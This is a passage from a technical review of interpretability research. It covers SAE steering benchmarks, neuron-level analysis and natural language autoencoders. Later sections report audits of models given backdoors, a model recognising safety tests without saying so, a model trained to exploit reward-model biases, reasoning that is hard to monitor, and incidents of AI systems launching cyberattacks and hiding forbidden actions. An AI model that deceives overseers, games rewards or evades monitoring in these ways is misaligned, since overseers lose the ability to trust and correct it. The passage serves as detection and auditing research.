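| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) | 54 | 2 | 1 |

Effects that share one direction are rare in both groups, occurring for 25 of 10,632 fact features (0.2%) and 3 of 239 operation features (1.3%). Effects stay within a few dimensions for 19% of fact features but only about 1% of operation features. Most of the other features either had diffuse effects or fitted none of the method's categories. Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to the uncategorised features, which make up more than half of each group.

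The scatter among operation features comes partly from how they were selected. A feature that is active for nearly every copied word, and helps to copy it, has to support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its effect has no fixed direction but may still be predictable from the prompt.

The results may also depend on the layer. Layer 12 is near the middle of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, where Arad and colleagues found few features that promote particular words, so consistent effects could be more common in later layers. Steering could also have more uniform effects than removal, because a large addition can overwhelm the rest of the activation.

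### Steering by label

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether features steer a model toward the concepts in their labels. For each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 labels from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE features. They compared steering with each labelled feature to other methods, most of which learned the concept from up to 144 examples generated by language models.

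A language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detected the concept in text. These are averages over the four layers:

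| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training small additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

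Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. Good detection therefore doesn't imply good steering, even for directions that don't come from an SAE. A probe's weights also cancel unrelated variation, so moving along them adds more than the concept.

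The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage when a label is wrong, because the other methods still learn the concept it names, while the SAE is stuck with the mislabelled feature. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor results are partly due to the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual tokens instead of broader ideas. AxBench therefore tests what can be predicted from the labels more directly than it tests what SAE features can do.

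### How defenders of SAEs reply

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong features. They repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. These scores are not far below LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580. Selection explains only part of the improvement, because their own scores without it were already 0.293 and 0.387. Selection also drops the concepts whose features fall below the threshold, while LoRA's scores cover all 500 concepts.

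Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to the tags those features best predicted, keeping up to 50 matches per forum. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with these features, the scores for several forums were about equal to LoRA's AxBench score but below prompting's.

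Dropping the output score from Jørgensen and Hansen's feature selection made only a modest difference. Features that reliably detected a topic usually steered toward it too, so detection and steering may be more closely linked for broad topics than for the token-level labels in AxBench. The comparison with LoRA is loose because LoRA's score comes from the original concepts. Prompting also did better on the forum topics, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also started with features that matched some tag well, whereas a user usually starts with a concept and needs to find a feature for it.

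Their method also needs labelled data, and doing without labels is one of the main attractions of SAEs. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a satirical song about interpretability, AxBench researcher Christopher Potts argues that supervision enters SAE research anyway, through curated training data and researchers' expectations. He also estimates that the computing to train the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost at least $210,000, and says that thousands of small supervised models can be cheaper than one large SAE.

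Jørgensen and Hansen reply that prompting is an unfair standard, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, useful for checking what a feature represents but not for running a product. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also identifies feature selection as a weak point, reporting that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer toward it.

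### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether successfully editing a model with an SAE shows that the SAE has learned the model's features. They trained SAEs in which some parts stayed random. Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and about 74,000 features.

One version freezes the decoder, so each feature has a random direction and training determines only when the feature is active. Another freezes the encoder weights, so what activates a feature is random apart from a threshold, while training sets its direction. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

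The score on the editing test, which used cities and countries, averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. Fully trained SAEs of one common type scored 0.72 to 0.74, and soft-frozen ones scored about the same or slightly higher. Those with a frozen encoder scored 0.63, and those with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62.

The near-tie comes from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could still improve the directions considerably.

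The fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison, and their scores overstate how well they did. An edit that changed nothing would average 0.5, because it would score 0 for the intended attribute and 1 for the others. Measured from that baseline, the frozen decoder kept about a third to a half of the trained SAE's advantage. Even that is notable for random directions. The test trains a mask to choose among tens of thousands of features, and a large enough random set will contain some useful combinations.

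In a probing test that used only the best feature for each concept, the SAE with a frozen decoder matched the trained SAE's accuracy of 0.70. This is less surprising, because its encoder, which detects features, was free to learn. The SAE with a frozen encoder still reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing, because with so many random detectors, some will match a concept by chance.

Labels had a similar problem. A language model that used written descriptions to predict where features would be active was right 88% of the time for soft-frozen features and 90% for trained ones. With a frozen encoder, though, only about 30% of features scored above 70%. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get scores similar to those for trained models, so a feature can have an accurate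 label without representing anything the model has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They suggest that new types of SAE should have to clearly outperform the random versions. Trained SAEs already do so on editing when compared with a fully frozen random version.

### Do SAEs with clearer features steer better?

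Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five SAE types and six sparsity levels. They gave each SAE an interpretability score, based on how well text descriptions of its features predicted their activity, and a steering score from the AxBench procedure. They checked how often the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering.

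Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. This is the share of SAE pairs in which the two scores agree on which SAE is better, minus the share in which they disagree. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs. Among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, the correlation was 0.54. With 520 or 820 active features, it was slightly negative, though those values could be due to chance.

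Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much strengthening them changed

C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + … + log p_k)

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. The paper reads a lower C as greater confidence, but this can be wrong. With k = 2, a change from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.05 makes the model more confident and raises C from 1.04 to 1.55. The selection uses only the size of the change, so this mistake doesn't affect it. Steering scores were 53% higher on average than with features selected by output score.

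After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. According to the paper's outline of the method, this second comparison related interpretability to the improvement from selection, not to the steering score itself. Both comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the better-described features within one SAE are better or worse for steering.

### What a label lets you predict

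We can use a label based on activating texts to predict where the feature will be active, if the label has been checked on new text of the same kind. The kind of text matters, as the "living room" feature that failed in French shows. But the label isn't enough to predict that adding the feature will make the model write about the concept, or that removing it will lower the same logits every time.

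Predicting what will happen when a feature is removed requires a description of the feature's effects. For a late-layer feature with a high output score, the list of words it promotes is a reasonable guide to steering. For a copying feature, the description has to refer to the prompt, as in "supports the word that came next last time". For a feature tied to a fact, the description may have to cover several related changes, such as a lower logit for one country and higher logits for competing countries. Anyone planning to remove a feature can test the description by removing the feature in a sample of the contexts where the change will apply, then comparing the results with those of removing randomly chosen features that are similarly active.

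## Reading neurons and written descriptions instead of learned features

An SAE is a separate network that only approximates the model, so researchers who study its features have to check whether each one belongs to the model or to the SAE. In 2026, several groups tried to avoid this problem, some by going back to studying the model's own neurons and others by training language models to describe activations in words.

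### Why researchers left neurons

Early work on image models found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but also some that didn't, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

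Superposition seemed to explain this. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts, with "dog" at (0.5, 0) and "apple" at (1, 0.5). If "heart" is at (0.5, 0.5), a dog and a heart together produce the same activations as an apple. Neither neuron has a meaning by itself, so researchers need to find the directions that represent concepts.

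Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* argued for learned features because artificially activating a feature changed the model's behaviour predictably, different models had largely the same features, and researchers could choose a coarser or finer view by changing the dictionary size. In later experiments, described in earlier sections, both the effects and the features were less consistent.

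In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list three reasons researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons. A single neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread across many neurons.

### A neuron with a gate

A neuron in a ReLU MLP computes ReLU(u·x + b) from its input activation x, which is the same formula that gives an SAE feature's strength. The neuron therefore has a flat decision boundary, u·x + b = 0, which is also one of the surfaces that divide activation space into polytopes. The neuron outputs zero on one side of this boundary and adds a multiple of a fixed vector w to the residual stream on the other.

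Llama and Qwen models use a gated design called SwiGLU. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, g for the gate and u for the input, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips to −0.28 at about z = −1.28. The neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, so its output always lies along the same line:

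| Gate score, g·x | Input score, u·x | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Adds 5.7w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Subtracts 5.7w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | Almost nothing |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 | Almost nothing |

The neuron has two flat boundaries instead of one. Crossing g·x = 0 opens or closes the gate, and crossing u·x = 0 reverses the sign of the output. Strong positive and strong negative activations can occur in quite different texts, so researchers often study them separately and call them the neuron's two poles.

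The region where a gated neuron is strongly active has a curved boundary. For an activation of 4, the input score must be about 5.5 when the gate score is 1, 2.3 when it is 2, and 1.0 when it is 4. A gated neuron can therefore detect a combination of two conditions that a single linear probe would not distinguish.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features wrongly used the entries of an MLP's output instead of its neurons. The neurons are the values before the MLP's final matrix, which mixes them together to produce the output. The output's entries are coordinates of the residual stream, where no direction is special.

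Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same kind of grammar task that Marks and colleagues had used for their feature circuits. For example, the model has to prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They chose the neurons with the largest estimated effects on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested them on 40 new pairs by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. If m is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

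(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

If these three values are 4.8, 1 and 5, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging the circuit's activations and leaving the rest intact. The same ratio should then be close to 0. If it isn't, the circuit has left out something that can do the task.

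Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits built from MLP output entries. SAE features still did somewhat better until the researchers changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. The usual method multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a slope averaged over several runs. The new method, RelP, replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output for the input being analyzed. For example, SiLU has a slope of zero at z = −1.28, so using only that slope would assign the input no influence, although the output is −0.28. RelP treats SiLU's factor 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as a constant, here 0.218, and multiplies it by −1.28 to get the full −0.28. RelP also needs one backward pass instead of ten.

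With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, as few as with SAE features for MLP outputs. But these neurons account only for the difference between singular and plural, because setting the other neurons to their average values preserves whatever the sentences have in common.

In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as identifying the city's state, and changing those neurons could change the model's answer.

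### The case against superposition

Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation from the start. Cammarata and another researcher found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does so, and knows of no other published circuit that fits the pattern.

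The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. If the model had mixed unrelated concepts because it lacked neurons, these changes shouldn't have helped. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all kinds of car where a larger model had several, but they didn't combine unrelated things.

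For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many of the apparent mixtures looked like gradual extensions of one job. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond also to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters together.

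Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how the researcher defines a job and how weak an activation has to be to be ignored. Explanations like the one for "do it yourself" are also risky, because someone who already knows which texts activate a neuron can often find a chain of associations between them. Such an explanation is more convincing when the researcher has watched the neuron change during training, as Cammarata did in some cases.

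### Removing weak activations and describing strong ones

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published a more systematic test, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each token at each layer, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss (its prediction error) rose by 2.9%.

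A small rise in loss can mean a larger drop in ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, and suggests asking how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a rise of 2.9% corresponds to 1.029²⁰ ≈ 1.8 times less compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting a typical 2024 SAE at a single layer was equivalent to reducing training compute by a factor of more than 10 or even 100. By this rough measure, removing the weak neurons does far less damage.

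To find out how many roles each neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

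- A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the removed neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- A model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

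The first test is easy because the alternatives are random. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, even the overly broad description "US states" would usually be enough to pick out the right passages. The second test is more demanding because the predicted strengths have to work inside the model, but it covers only strong activations, which the researchers also found easiest to describe.

### What a neuron adds

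Shone, an Anthropic fellow at the time, and Dunlap, an Anthropic researcher, judged neurons by their output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes "John" more likely in both of these seemingly unrelated cases. Its activations are negative, so it does this by subtracting its output vector.

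The neuron's existing description doesn't mention "John". It comes from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, in which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the texts that activate them. Like descriptions of SAE features, such descriptions can miss how a neuron affects the output.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens averages the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes described earlier, over many token positions. This gives one linear map per layer, which turns a vector into a list of likely words. According to *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), a few noisy positions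 can spoil the average. For example, if a single entry has slopes of 2, 2, 2 and −10 at four positions, the average is −1, although the effect is positive at three of them.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

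The 1% figure doesn't address researchers' original worry, which was that a single neuron can activate on unrelated subjects. The "John" neuron still does, so its activity alone isn't enough to identify the subject of the text. A fixed output vector doesn't guarantee a fixed effect either. Every SAE feature also has one direction, but when Hoang and colleagues removed features, the effects on the logits usually varied with context. The J-lens averages over contexts, so it can't detect this variation.

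### Neurons as ready-made tools

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether neurons are useful for safety work. They treated each neuron as a steering vector with a built-in condition for when to apply it. For each task, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words their output vectors promoted. This needed no labelled examples or training.

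The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE probes had also failed to beat ordinary trained probes, but they require training an SAE first, whereas the neurons are already in the model. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

Neurons also make it easy to compare a model before and after further training, because each neuron in the new version has a counterpart in the old one. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. The behaviours included backdoors activated by a particular trigger and broad misbehaviour that followed training on a narrow bad example. Comparing neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours from the weights.

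In another case, they examined public models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

### How many neurons, and on what text?

The strongest challenge to the Goodfire figures came from an independent replication. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense, meaning they have no router. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose in every dense family:

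| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 SAE features were active on an average token at the layer studied, though they left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Neurons don't have this reconstruction error, but many more of them are needed. The grammar experiment used only 200 neurons because explaining one contrast takes far fewer than preserving everything the model predicts.

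The Goodfire figure also leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token regardless of routing. inneratom-ai found that including it raises the share of active neurons kept in the same model under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

The router may make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives tokens that are already sorted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The replication didn't include this check for the model that Goodfire studied, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives.

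testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a separate problem, the choice of text. Safety researchers most need explanations for unexpected behaviour, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they matter most. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should help to predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

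### Where superposition could remain

If every neuron had one clear job, that would be evidence against superposition among neurons, but the residual stream could still use superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each layer, and they all write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another. Unless a great many neurons share directions, their outputs must interfere, and later layers have to work despite this interference.

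Looking only at neurons also leaves out attention, which builds much of the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A neuron may respond to one stretch of that curve, as some did in Gemma 3 4B, but researchers still have to piece the curve together from a list of such neurons, just as they do with SAE features.

Arora and colleagues give the main practical arguments against learned features. An SAE leaves an unexplained error, splits concepts into several features, and takes a lot of compute to apply throughout a model's training. These are faults of current dictionaries, and they make neurons an attractive starting point, but they don't show that a model's concepts match its neurons. For example, a researcher may be able to read every neuron that contributes to recalling a fact and still not know how the contributions combine.

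### Passing an activation through words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a paragraph of text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, has only the model's earlier layers and tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

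The text is an information bottleneck because the reconstructor receives no other input. Both parts learn to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The score is the fraction of variance explained, as for an SAE.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise passages by imagining what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one, and trained both parts on these summaries. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, which raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

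### Testing the descriptions

In some tests, the researchers changed a description and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and usually ended its own line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the next one. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt activations from both versions and used the difference between them as a steering vector.

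When the vector was at least half as long as the activation, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. But the edit worked cleanly only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect in this model.

Steering toward "mouse" might just make that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't name any number. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

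The most useful confirmation of the descriptions came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

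Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a safety test without mentioning it. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to a test. This rule flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% for a standard coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic tended to lower the rate, which is what we would expect if the descriptions track recognition. The rates are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strongly the model represents a situation as a test, because the flagging rule is arbitrary.

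In a final test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Researchers had trained this model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not their common cause.

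### Accurate reconstruction, false description

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just processed. For a passage about Korean royal history, one description wrongly said that the text named a particular historical source. Broad themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

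This is possible because training rewards a description only for helping the reconstructor. If a false detail, such as the name of a Korean chronicle, leads the reconstructor to nearly the same vector as "Korean royal history", training doesn't penalize it. On average, removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

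The two parts could also develop a private code. A 500-token text from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 500 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 8,300 bits, far more than a reader takes from its meaning. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in their ordinary meaning. But in early experiments without the initial summaries, some verbalizers gradually began to produce garbled text while reconstruction kept improving.

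A verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can add plausible inferences of its own. In the experiment with the altered Haiku, the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents. When a description mentioned reward model biases, the information could have come from the activation, the verbalizer or both. Such a description is still useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about what the activation contains. Readers can easily catch false claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way.

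Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. Each text can be checked by running it through the original model and measuring how well its activation matches. The texts matched new activations better than those from an NLA or a search of existing text, and activated 89% of SAE features that hadn't been used in training. They identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well as NLAs did. Like other activating examples, though, they are evidence of what activates a direction, not of how it affects the output.

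NLAs are also limited by the compute they need. Reinforcement learning for one 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. NLAs also produce hundreds of tokens for every activation, so covering a whole transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

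One reason is that safety work already needs interpretability to explain misaligned behaviour and to catch it during training and use. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey also mentions real incidents, including AI systems launching cyberattacks on people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, often before anyone has a full theory of how the model works.

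The team is also working on monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic had already used NLAs in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It warns that NLA descriptions can be wrong, and it tries to confirm them with independent methods before fully trusting them.
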